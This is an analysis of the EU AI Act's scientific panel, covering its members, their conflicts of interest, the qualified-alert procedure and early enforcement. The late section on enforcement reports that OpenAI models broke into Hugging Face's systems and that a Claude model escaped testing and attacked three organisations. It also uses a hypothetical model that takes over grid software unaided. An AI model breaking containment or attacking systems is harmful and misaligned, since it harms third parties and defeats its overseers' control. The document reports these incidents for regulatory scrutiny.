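All 27 member states have at least one national on the list published by the European Commission. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three. Iceland and Norway have one each and Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members, one fewer than the quota would have allowed, come from outside the EU and the EEA: two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

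The members' nationalities often don't show where they work. Mantas Mazeika has one of Lithuania's two seats and is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco (CAIS, 2026). The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced the selection of the Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese members. The University of Cambridge names five panel members, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, who belong or used to belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They hold five different nationalities, so one research centre has links to more members than any country is allowed.

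Most members are academics, and ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers (ELLIS, 2026). The others include people who test AI models professionally and people from policy organisations. At least two have been politicians: Emilija Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation, and Halldóra Mogensen sat in Iceland's parliament.

Several members have well-known links to AI companies or to the AI Office. The declarations may add others, such as shares and grants.

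| Member | Link |
| --- | --- |
| Miles Brundage, Jacob Hilton | Used to work at OpenAI |
| Kamilė Lukošiūtė | Used to work at Anthropic |
| Karl Tuyls | Used to work at Google DeepMind |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Hjalmar Wijk | Has worked at METR, a contractor of the AI Office |
| Adam Gleave | Co-founded FAR.AI, a contractor of the AI Office |
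| Markus Anderljung | Has worked at GovAI, a subcontractor of FAR.AI |
| Alessandro Abate | Chosen as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor |

None of these links alone breaks the rules. A former employee may still have friends at the company or own shares in it, but may also have left because of disagreements with it, and will know where its safety work is weak. Funding creates looser connections. CAIS, FAR.AI and GovAI have all received grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. His investment could influence an opinion about an Anthropic model only through several steps, so it is a much weaker concern than a direct contract.

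The panel members' links to the AI Office deserve more attention because the rules barely cover them. The Office divided a €9.08 million contract for help with AI safety into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years. It will build risk models and tests, assess advanced models and brief the Commission regularly. The panel advises on methods for testing models, so Gleave, who helped to found FAR.AI, could end up judging its work.

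The regulation bars contracts with providers but contains no similar bar on contracts with the Commission. Article 7 covers only a related case, in which the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission must then consider whether the appointment would compromise a task the member already has on the panel and, if so, give that task to someone else. Money from the Office weakens an expert's independence from political superiors, though it doesn't make the expert dependent on AI companies and may even reduce that dependence.

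If Abate has kept his seat, his position is the most awkward, because he would have to follow instructions in one role and refuse them in the other. The implementing regulation does not prohibit holding both roles.

### Criticism of the membership

Before the Commission appointed the panel, ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL thought the Commission had to eliminate conflicts of interest because it could not manage them in such a field. It suggested that if too few experts were free of conflicts, those with conflicts could sit on the Advisory Forum instead.

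ICCL also argued that strict rules on conflicts of interest would help the Commission to win in court, as well as protecting the experts from industry. In *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a refusal to authorise a medicine because of an expert's conflict of interest. A provider could try the same argument against an order that relied on the panel's advice.

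Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, was more worried about a lack of expertise. The best people in the field often have some ties to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models. Zenner thought this acceptable as long as the panel had a decent number of members without such ties and was impartial as a group. The national quotas seemed a bigger problem because small countries might have nobody with deep knowledge of the most advanced models, and Zenner feared a panel of generalists.

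The panel the Commission appointed looks closer to Zenner's wishes than to ICCL's. It includes several people who have tested models independently of the companies that make them, the experience Zenner most wanted. Some of the quota seats went to specialists who work abroad, such as Mazeika. This suggests that the quotas kept out less expertise than Zenner feared, though it doesn't prove that every seat went to the strongest candidate.

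Relying on the panel to be impartial as a group works better for votes than for drafting. One or two members with a conflict of interest will rarely decide the panel's vote on a qualified alert. But for ordinary tasks the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the drafting, and two contributors. If one of them has a conflict, that is a third of the team, and the other 57 members may never learn what the team left out. ICCL's stricter standard would make more sense for these small teams than for the whole panel, where it would exclude a lot of useful knowledge.

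Neither critic said much about experts who campaign for a policy. In November 2026, Uuk reports, The Future Society co-signed an open letter urging EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on the most advanced models. A provider could cite Moës's history there as evidence of bias. An opinion about AI risk isn't a financial interest, and a panel that excluded everyone who had taken a position would lack many people who know the subject. Still, a wish for strict enforcement could bias a finding as easily as a wish for lenient enforcement, so the form sensibly asks about public positions.

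### Working through the Secretariat

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's Secretariat. Its staff identify conflicts of interest, check that members follow the rules of procedure, and process requests from national authorities for expert help. The panel's 60 members have other jobs and would struggle to organise themselves without this support. But the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre are both part of the Commission, and the panel has no staff of its own.

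The Secretariat also controls the panel's rules of procedure. It proposes the rules and the members vote on them by majority, so they can reject rules they dislike, but they cannot adopt any without the Secretariat's agreement. The rules cover how the panel carries out its tasks and how it votes, including by "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This arrangement weakens political independence and, more indirectly, the independence of findings, since a short deadline in August could allow a text to pass that few members had read.

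The regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the rules of procedure without undue delay. The Commission's page on the panel did not include them when it was last updated, on 5 November 2026. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the European Commission's account of the 23 November meeting, does not mention their adoption either. The European Commission (2024) published rules of procedure for the AI Board, and the Advisory Forum adopted its own on 16 November, according to Uuk. Either the panel was still working without agreed rules almost six months after its appointment, or the Secretariat had not put them where the public would look for them. Ordinary delay could explain both, but without seeing the rules, outsiders can't check whether anyone is breaking them.

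Most of the panel's work is likely to start with the AI Office. The Commission, in consultation with the chair, chooses which members do a task. It must ask them first, and members can volunteer. At the November meeting, the Office presented its priorities that needed scientific input and invited members to suggest further topics "for discussion with the AI Office". A supervisor legitimately needs answers to its own questions, but if the Commission can choose both the question and the people who answer it, it can avoid an unwelcome finding without changing anyone's draft.

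The main safeguard is Article 7(2), which lets members prepare qualified alerts or other work on their own initiative at any time. It protects both the panel's political independence and its findings, because the panel can investigate a risk that the Office has ignored. Members can also seek outside evidence through a public hearing, which the chair may ask the Secretariat to organise if at least three members request it. The call requires the Secretariat's agreement to hold a hearing, although the regulation does not.

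Under Article 9, experts receive pay when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. The regulation provides no pay for work that members begin themselves, apparently including an alert, so they would probably do this work unpaid. The Commission does reimburse travel costs, within the limits of its budget, and subsistence costs if the Secretariat considers this appropriate.

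Suppose three members suspect that a new model can help amateurs make a nerve agent. The Office pays them to investigate only if it asks them to. Otherwise, they have to use their evenings or persuade their employers to give them time. A professor with a light teaching load or a researcher at a well-funded think tank may manage this, but someone who lives on consulting fees may not. So the pay rule weakens political independence by making the Office's questions more attractive to work on than the panel's own. It may also make some experts rely more on outside funders, including those with ties to industry.

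One argument for the rule is that experts who could start paid work whenever they liked could increase their own pay, and the Commission has to control its spending. A fixed annual payment to every member, or a small budget that the chair could spend, would avoid this problem without letting the Office decide which work is paid.

### Publishing opinions

The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay. This protects findings from political pressure, since published opinions are hard to suppress. But Article 12 makes exceptions for confidential business information, trade secrets and the "strategic interests of the Union". The exceptions for business information mostly protect companies, although they also encourage providers to share documents that the panel needs.

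The phrase "strategic interests" is much vaguer, and the regulation does not define it. It would be easy to defend withholding an opinion that explained how to bypass a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, because publishing it would endanger people. But the phrase could also cover an opinion that embarrassed the Commission during trade talks with Washington, or one that harmed a European developer the Commission wanted to promote. Withholding either to protect a policy would be politicisation, but the wording of Article 12 might make it lawful.

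The call points to a narrower reading, with exceptions only where publication would harm an interest protected by the EU's law on access to documents. Those interests include public security, international relations and commercial secrets, so even under this reading the Secretariat could withhold an opinion for diplomatic reasons. The regulation doesn't require the Secretariat to explain why it withholds an opinion, or to publish the parts that would do no harm. It also doesn't give the panel a right to publish an opinion itself, and members who reveal confidential material can lose their seats. No opinions had appeared on the panel's page by 5 November 2026, so it is too early to tell how broadly the Secretariat will interpret the exception.

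## How does a qualified alert work, and who can stop it?

Nobody outside the scientific panel can stop it from adopting a qualified alert. The AI Office has no vote, but it has a lot of control over the evidence the panel can collect beforehand, and it can close an alert afterwards without giving a reason.

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel send alerts, and Articles 15 to 19 of the implementing regulation set out the procedure. The European Commission adopted that regulation in March 2025, more than a year before it appointed the panel's members.

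### Two grounds for an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert when it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, which would put it in the systemic-risk class.

In an alert about risk, the members have to identify a concrete risk, which probably excludes a general worry that models are becoming too capable. "Union level" suggests that a problem confined to one product or one small country would not be enough, though Article 90 does not define the phrase. However, the members need only "reason to suspect", which is a much lower standard than proof, and a test that other researchers could repeat would probably meet it.

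The classification ground covers models the Commission has missed. Suppose a company trains a model with three times the threshold amount of computation and doesn't notify anyone. Panel members might be able to estimate the computation from the number of chips in the company's data centre and how long they ran. The designation criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024), a copy of that part of the Act, allow this kind of estimate, since the cost, duration or energy use of training can stand in for a direct count of operations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, such alerts are meant to supplement the Office's own monitoring.

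Article 52 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk after an alert about a concrete risk. The drafting is a little careless, because the article doesn't mention alerts about classification, which most obviously call for designation. This probably makes little difference, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative and can use whatever the panel has told it.

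An alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant, such as the results of members' own tests. The Office must provide a secure interface for the panel to send, correct or withdraw alerts. The regulation leaves open whether withdrawing one requires another vote.

### Thirty-one votes

The panel needs a simple majority of its members to adopt an alert. With 60 members, that is 31 votes, however many members take part. A member who doesn't vote therefore has the same effect as one who votes no. If 15 members don't reply, supporters need 31 of the remaining 45 votes, or 69%.

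Conflicts of interest make the majority harder to reach, because a member who has to abstain still counts towards the 60. If ten members had to abstain because of their past work for a provider, an alert about that provider's model would need 31 of the other 50 votes, or 62%. Strict conflict rules protect the panel from companies' influence, but they would also make it harder to warn about a company that many members have worked for.

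The panel's rules of procedure could change these odds. If they allowed an alert to pass by the silence procedure, members who didn't reply would in effect support it. The provider could then easily challenge the alert by pointing out that many of its supposed supporters might never have opened the file. The rules could perhaps also raise the threshold, because the regulation requires "at least" a simple majority and lets the panel add more specific procedures. The Secretariat must agree to the rules, so the Commission's staff have a say in how the panel votes on alerts.

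In the regulation's preamble, the Commission justifies the majority requirement by the consequences an alert could have for a provider. That is a fair reason not to let three worried members send one alone. But when only a few specialists understand a risk, they have to convince a lot of people from other fields.

### Getting evidence from a provider

Panel members can read what a company publishes, test models that are on the market, and hold hearings. Those sources reveal little about a model that a company has not released or about tests that it has kept to itself. For such information the panel depends on the AI Office, because only the Commission can compel a provider to answer. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the panel may ask the Commission to use that power on its behalf. The regulation divides the process into several steps:

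1. A member whom the Secretariat has appointed as rapporteur for the task draws up the request.
2. At least one third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, authorises the rapporteur to send it.
3. The request has to show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information and is asking for no more than the task needs.
4. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it asks the rapporteur for more detail, the request does not count as complete until the answer arrives.
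5. If the Office agrees, it may prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the provider. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
6. Before seeing the documents, the rapporteur promises to use them only for the stated purpose and explains how they will stay confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

The Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions on them. If it refuses a request, the panel therefore has a written explanation and the member states have some record of the refusal, which makes it hard for the Office to refuse for a bad reason without anyone noticing.

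The test in the third step doesn't suit alerts very well. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk. If it already has one, an unhelpful official could argue that it doesn't need the provider's documents to write the alert. The sensible answer is that the documents might disprove the suspicion and prevent a false alarm. But the test in the regulation is whether a refusal "will prevent" the rapporteur from carrying out the task, and an official could read those words narrowly.

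If the documents do arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read them. An alert needs the votes of 31 members, so at least 28 would have to vote for it without having seen the provider's own evidence. The regulation doesn't make clear how much the three may tell their colleagues. There is good reason to restrict access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or instructions for misusing a model. But the restriction means that the panel's vote may depend heavily on three people whom the Commission has chosen.

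### Does an alert that the panel starts itself have a rapporteur?

Members can start work on an alert without the Office's permission, but it is much less clear that they can get evidence for it from a provider.

Under Article 15 of the regulation, only a rapporteur whom the Secretariat has appointed can ask for a provider's documents. Under Article 7, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each of the panel's tasks. Article 68 of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists sending alerts among those tasks, so the Commission can appoint a rapporteur for an alert that members have started themselves. But it has no clear duty to do so, no deadline, and no obligation to explain why it hasn't.

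On a strict reading, then, the Office can avoid an awkward request by leaving the post of rapporteur empty. Twenty members, or even all 60, could want the documents, but nobody would be entitled to ask for them. The Office would have to give reasons for refusing a proper request, but without a rapporteur it would never receive one.

The panel would have a decent argument against this reading. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, another passage from the Act's preamble, describes alerts and then provides a way to obtain information from providers so that the panel can perform "those tasks". Parliament and the member states evidently meant the panel to have access to information when it prepares an alert. Article 91 also refers to a request "from the scientific panel" and doesn't mention a rapporteur. The Commission added the rapporteur requirement later, in the regulation, and it should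 not use an implementing rule to defeat the purpose of the Act's mechanism. Still, Article 91 says only that the Commission "may" pass on the panel's request, so even a successful argument would not guarantee the documents.

If the Office decides to act on an alert, the Secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. The panel is not guaranteed a rapporteur earlier, while it is still trying to find out whether there is something to investigate.

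The panel's rules of procedure might solve the problem, for example by committing the Secretariat to appoint a rapporteur whenever 20 members support work on an alert, though the Secretariat would have to agree. An informal arrangement could also work, with the Office including the panel's questions in its own requests to companies. The Office has already done this once, but it could stop if it no longer welcomed the questions.

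### Two weeks to decide

Once the Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to launch any measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. If it decides not to, it must close the alert.

The Office can lengthen this period by asking for more information. The alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives, and the Office's two weeks start only after that. The regulation doesn't limit how many times the Office can do this. It also lets the Office put its questions to "the requesting member", a phrase that seems to come from the rules on requests for documents. An alert comes from a majority of the panel, so it is unclear who should answer or whether the answer needs another vote. The Office could also ask for information that only the provider has, which the panel would need the Office's help to get.

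Two weeks is a short time to judge a complicated technical claim, and some questions to the provider will be reasonable. The deadline also covers only the choice of a first step. A short list of questions counts as a measure, so the Office can meet the deadline without committing to much.

The Office must inform the Board before launching a measure. The Board can give an opinion but cannot veto the measure or the alert. Neither Article 90 nor the regulation clearly requires the Office to tell the Board when it closes an alert, although the regulation does require reports to the Board on the panel's requests for documents, which are usually less important. Since the Office prepares the Board's agenda, the member states' representatives might learn of a closure only if one of them asks.

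The regulation doesn't specify who signs the decision. Closing an alert imposes nothing on a company, so it would probably count as routine management. A director or director-general could then close one without the 27 commissioners discussing it.

### What the Commission can do after an alert

The mildest response is a request for information under Article 91, which the provider must answer by a set deadline. The European Commission can fine the provider under Article 101 for false or incomplete answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request.

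Evaluating a model is a much bigger step, and under the European Commission's *Article 92* the Office must consult the Board first. The Office can examine the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can do so to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the provider's documents have not settled the question. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert about a concrete risk, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk class. If the panel warned about a model outside that class, the Commission would have to either designate it first or rely on the power to check compliance.

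Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can send the model questions and may also get access to its source code, its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and the computers that run it. They can have as much access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't see which weaknesses the evaluators are looking for. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

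The Commission may appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. It must consider any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation on the panel has no such look-back period. The provider can object to an evaluator it considers biased or unqualified. A panel member who voted for the alert could apparently then test the model. The provider might well complain, but that member may also understand the suspected problem best.

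Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can tell a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so an alert alone is not enough. The provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission makes them binding, it can declare that there are no further grounds for action. The panel has no vote on whether the commitments are good enough.

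All this could take months. In emergencies, the 2026 rules let the Commission impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But it needs evidence that at first sight shows an infringement of the Act, so it could not use these measures against a dangerous model whose provider seemed to have followed every rule.

Designation under Article 52, by contrast, puts the model in the systemic-risk class and so gives its provider the extra duties, without adding a finding about a particular danger. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give new reasons. Designation is also public, since the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

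The regulation's article on handling alerts doesn't mention designation. Taken literally, it requires the Office to close an alert even when the Office agrees with the panel, if the only step needed is to designate the model, because the Office is launching nothing under Articles 91 to 93. Counting closed alerts could therefore overstate how often the Office ignored the panel, unless the count is checked against the list of designated models.

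### Closing an alert, and keeping it quiet

The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help. The regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert, although an alert needs the support of 31 experts and a request for documents needs only 20.

The 2026 rules are stricter about closing formal proceedings against providers, which the Commission can do only by a decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, that company has a right to comment before the case is closed. The panel has no equivalent right when the Office closes an alert the panel has issued.

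The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, so the panel could argue that the Office owes it an explanation anyway. That argument is uncertain because the right protects people whose own affairs the administration is handling, and the panel is an adviser. Nothing prevents the panel from sending a second alert about the same model, but if the Office gave no reasons for closing the first, members would have to guess what was missing.

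It is also unclear whether the public would learn of an alert. The Secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", with some exceptions. An alert is an opinion in the ordinary sense, since it gives the panel's reasoned view on a matter within its tasks. But the regulation covers alerts in a separate chapter, never calls them opinions, and requires the panel to send them through a secure channel. The Secretariat could defend either reading. No rule requires it to publish the closure of an alert, or even the number of alerts in a year.

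Secrecy is sometimes right, but the Secretariat could publish an alert's date and outcome without revealing dangerous details. The regulation doesn't require even this. The European Commission's page on the panel listed no alerts when it was last updated on 5 November 2026. There had probably been none, but there may have been alerts that weren't published.

Providers have limited access too. A company facing a fine has a right to see the Commission's file, but not the panel's internal documents or correspondence, so panel members can discuss a model frankly without expecting the company to read their messages.

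### One alert, two outcomes

Heron is a hypothetical model, made by a company outside the EU and already in the systemic-risk class. In February 2027, two panel members test it on a copy of the software that controls many European electricity grids. In 14 of 20 attempts, Heron takes over the software with no human help. The company has told the AI Office that Heron can do this only with an expert's guidance. On 1 March, the two members tell the Secretariat that they are preparing an alert and would like a rapporteur.

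The table follows the case twice from the same starting point. Each row is a point at which someone has discretion.

| Decision | Who decides | Version that ends in an evaluation | Version that ends in closure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint a rapporteur? | Commission, after consulting the chair | Yes, on 8 March, with two contributors | No, without explanation |
| Ask for the company's own test results? | The rapporteur, with at least 20 members | Yes, 24 members agree on 15 March | Not possible without a rapporteur |
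| Pass the request to the company? | AI Office and Commission | Yes, on 29 March | Does not arise |
| Let the rapporteur read the results? | AI Office | Yes, on 19 April | Does not arise |
| Adopt the alert? | At least 31 members | Yes, with 41 votes on 3 May | Yes, with 33 votes on 3 May |
| Ask the panel for more information? | AI Office | No | Yes, on 14 May; the panel answers on 25 June |
| Launch a measure? | AI Office | Yes, an evaluation, on 17 May | No, it closes the alert on 9 July |

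In the first version, the company's own tests also show that Heron succeeded without help. The rapporteur tells the panel that the documents support the alert, which persuades some of the doubters. The Office informs and consults the Board, then decides to evaluate Heron. It still has to decide how much access to demand, whether to appoint panel members as evaluators, and what to do with the results. It could instead have made a request for information, which would have satisfied the regulation with much less effort.

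In the second version, the members' only evidence is their own 20 attempts. Several colleagues wonder whether the copied software was realistic, and the alert passes with two votes to spare, so it would have failed if three of its supporters had been on holiday. The Office then asks whether Heron also works against the versions that grid operators currently use. The members take six weeks to answer, partly because they have other jobs. The Office closes the alert two weeks later, almost ten weeks after the vote, and nobody has missed a deadline or broken a rule.

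There could be good reasons for everything the officials did in the second version. The specialists who would have made suitable rapporteurs may have been busy. The question about current software was fair. Perhaps the Office's own staff had already tested Heron and found that it fails against systems with the latest updates, in which case closure was right. Or someone in the Commission may not have wanted a dispute with the company's government that summer. The 33 members who voted for the alert couldn't tell which explanation was true, and the public might never learn of the alert.

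### Is an alert more than advice?

An alert is arguably only advice, because the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving one, but nothing in Article 90 obliges it to. The Commission can also demand information to check compliance, evaluate a systemic-risk model or designate a new one on its own initiative, without an alert. A company that has built a product on someone else's model can also prompt a case through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Panel members contributed some of the questions the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026, but the European Commission did not mention an alert in its account.

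If the Office already suspects a danger, it can evaluate the model without waiting for the panel, because the words "in particular" in Article 92 make an alert only one possible reason for investigating a systemic risk. Summaries of the Act can make an alert sound more necessary than it is. Christoph describes an alert and insufficient information from the provider as the two routes to an evaluation, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert "allows" the Commission to use its powers.

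Even so, an alert differs from an ordinary opinion, which the Office can leave unanswered for years, because the Office must either act on an alert or close the matter. Recital 163 also describes alerts as something that will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Recitals don't bind the Commission, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one suggests that lawmakers expected the Office to follow up on most alerts.

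The majority vote also makes closing an alert risky for officials. At least 31 experts would have backed the warning, perhaps including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field. If the model later caused serious harm, members of the European Parliament would want to know who had closed the alert and why. Sending the provider some questions is safer and takes less effort than any other available measure, so the Office would probably answer most alerts that way.

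The panel could also have some influence without voting to send an alert. If the chair tells the Office privately that more than 30 members are ready to support one, the Office may prefer to investigate first and avoid receiving it. From outside, though, a panel that worked this way would look the same as one that was too timid or too busy to send an alert.

A published alert would put immediate pressure on the Office, but an unpublished one would do so only if it leaked or the feared harm occurred. Officials who think the harm unlikely may risk ignoring it. The argument about the majority vote is therefore convincing for alerts that become public but fairly weak for those that stay secret.

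The EU has a stronger model in finance. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the whole financial system, can send recommendations to governments and supervisors, who must act on them or justify not acting. A similar rule for alerts would still leave the decision with the Commission. The 33 members in the Heron case would also have received an answer, even if the Office had to send it in confidence.

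## What have the AI Office and the panel done so far?

Since gaining enforcement powers four months ago, the AI Office has spent its time asking companies questions, some of which the panel helped to write. The Commission had hoped to have the panel's help a year earlier.

### The year without a panel

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission was relying on the panel in the meantime. The Commission believed that, from August 2025, the Office could act on the panel's qualified alerts by assessing systemic risks and models' capabilities. It also hoped that the prospect of an alert would encourage companies to sign its voluntary code of practice.

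The legal basis for this plan was rather weak. Article 68 makes alerts one of the panel's tasks, and Article 52 lets the Commission put a model in the systemic-risk class after an alert. Both applied from August 2025. But Article 90, which sets out how alerts work, applied only from August 2026, along with the powers to demand documents and evaluate models. An alert during that year could have led to a designation, and would have embarrassed the provider if it became public, but the Commission could not have used it to force a company to hand anything over.

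The panel had no members, and so could send no alerts, for ten of the twelve months that its alerts were supposed to cover. The call for experts ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, so even a very quick selection would have left the first weeks uncovered. The Commission then took eight and a half months to announce the members, on 1 June 2026.

The European Commission's page on the panel describes how officials chose the members but not why it took so long, and no other official explanation seems to be public. Some of the time must have gone on checking 60 experts for conflicts of interest, meeting the nationality limits, and giving preference to the underrepresented gender when candidates were equally qualified. The Office was also short of staff. These reasons are plausible, but they are guesses, and a wish to put off early warnings could also explain the delay.

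The Office did finish other work around this time. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a copy of an August 2025 Commission notice, mentions guidelines on who has to comply and a template for summarising training data. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. The Office relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily with anything beyond guidance.

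### The first requests for information

The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The Office opened a confidential channel through which people who work with providers can report possible violations of the Act. This could be important because an employee may know about a failed test that the company does not want to disclose.

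The Office took its first formal step in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives the same number.

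Official statements confirm the requests but apparently not the number. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent them, and she mentioned them again in a speech to the panel in October. Neither the European Commission's page about the panel nor its account of the November meeting gives the figure of 30, so for now it depends on the spokesman's statement.

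The Commission hasn't named the companies, but Virkkunen told Reuters in an interview that some were Chinese (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). The article also mentions possible fines of up to 7% of turnover, which is the Act's ceiling for banned practices, not for general-purpose models.

Some providers received no formal request. According to Nemko Digital, Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them in recent months. This fits the Office's general preference for dialogue. But the Commission can fine a company for a false answer to a formal request, while a misleading answer in an informal meeting carries much less risk, so the Office may have the least reliable answers from the companies in closest contact with it.

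Sending questions to more than 30 companies on three continents is also about the least confrontational way to use a new power, because it doesn't accuse any of them of wrongdoing. The requests show that the Office was ready to start work within a month, but they are little evidence of how it would treat a company it suspected of breaking the rules.

### From talks to threats

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were a harder test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both cases as agents breaking out of test environments.

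The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before it could demand anything from them, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). Its tone was much sharper by 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told a press briefing that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

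Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report of 14 October cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). So the Office began with dialogue but didn't accept whatever the companies offered. It sent the formal requests about ten weeks after its powers began.

### The special meeting of 9 October

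The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The European Commission lists the topics as incidents in which people lost control of models, "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems).

Most of what is known about the experts' views comes from a Euronews report, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The experts said that leading labs were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. They worried that many incidents might go unreported. They also said that more capable models tended to drift further from the goals their designers had set.

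Such a blunt message to a commissioner is some evidence that members feel free to speak. But the panel has not published an opinion setting it out, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 60 members agreed, what evidence they relied on or whether anyone dissented. A written opinion would also be harder for the Commission to ignore than a news report about a meeting.

On the same day, Virkkunen told Reuters that the EU's rules could deal with rogue AI. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) quotes her as saying Europe was "well equipped" and the Act covered the "whole life cycle" of these models. According to Dunya News, she dismissed complaints from some technology companies that the rules were already out of date. She also said that the panel's recommendations would inform the guidance regulators give companies on evaluating models.

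Virkkunen's view predated her meeting with the panel. Uuk, writing on 6 October, says she had already praised the Act at a conference as a strong basis for tackling such problems, and AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was insisting the law was powerful enough. The reports of her interview don't make clear whether she gave it before or after hearing the panel. The dates therefore don't strongly support the reading that she announced the answer on the day she was supposed to be listening to her experts.

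Her statement doesn't contradict the experts' warning either. A law can be adequate even if companies don't follow it, and the panel has not publicly called the Act inadequate. Whether the Commission has enough legal power is also partly a political judgement, which a commissioner is entitled to make.

However, Virkkunen took a public position before the panel had published any advice. If members later conclude that the Act has a serious gap, they will have to contradict the commissioner responsible for the department that helped select them. Some might hesitate, especially if they want a second term. This is a reason to watch what the panel writes about the Act, but not evidence that anyone has held back so far.

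### What the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name any company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared the same day and named two companies, which made it easy to confuse the August requests with those about the incidents. The table separates the two sets of requests, based on Constantin, Dunya News, Stanciuc and the European Commission.

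| | General requests | Requests about the incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent | From late August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Recipients | More than 30 companies, not named | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Subjects | Safety and security, with further questions on transparency and copyright | Every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the company had changed as a result |
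| Panel's part | None reported | Contributed questions |
| Replies | Virkkunen was assessing them on 9 October | Both companies had replied by early December |

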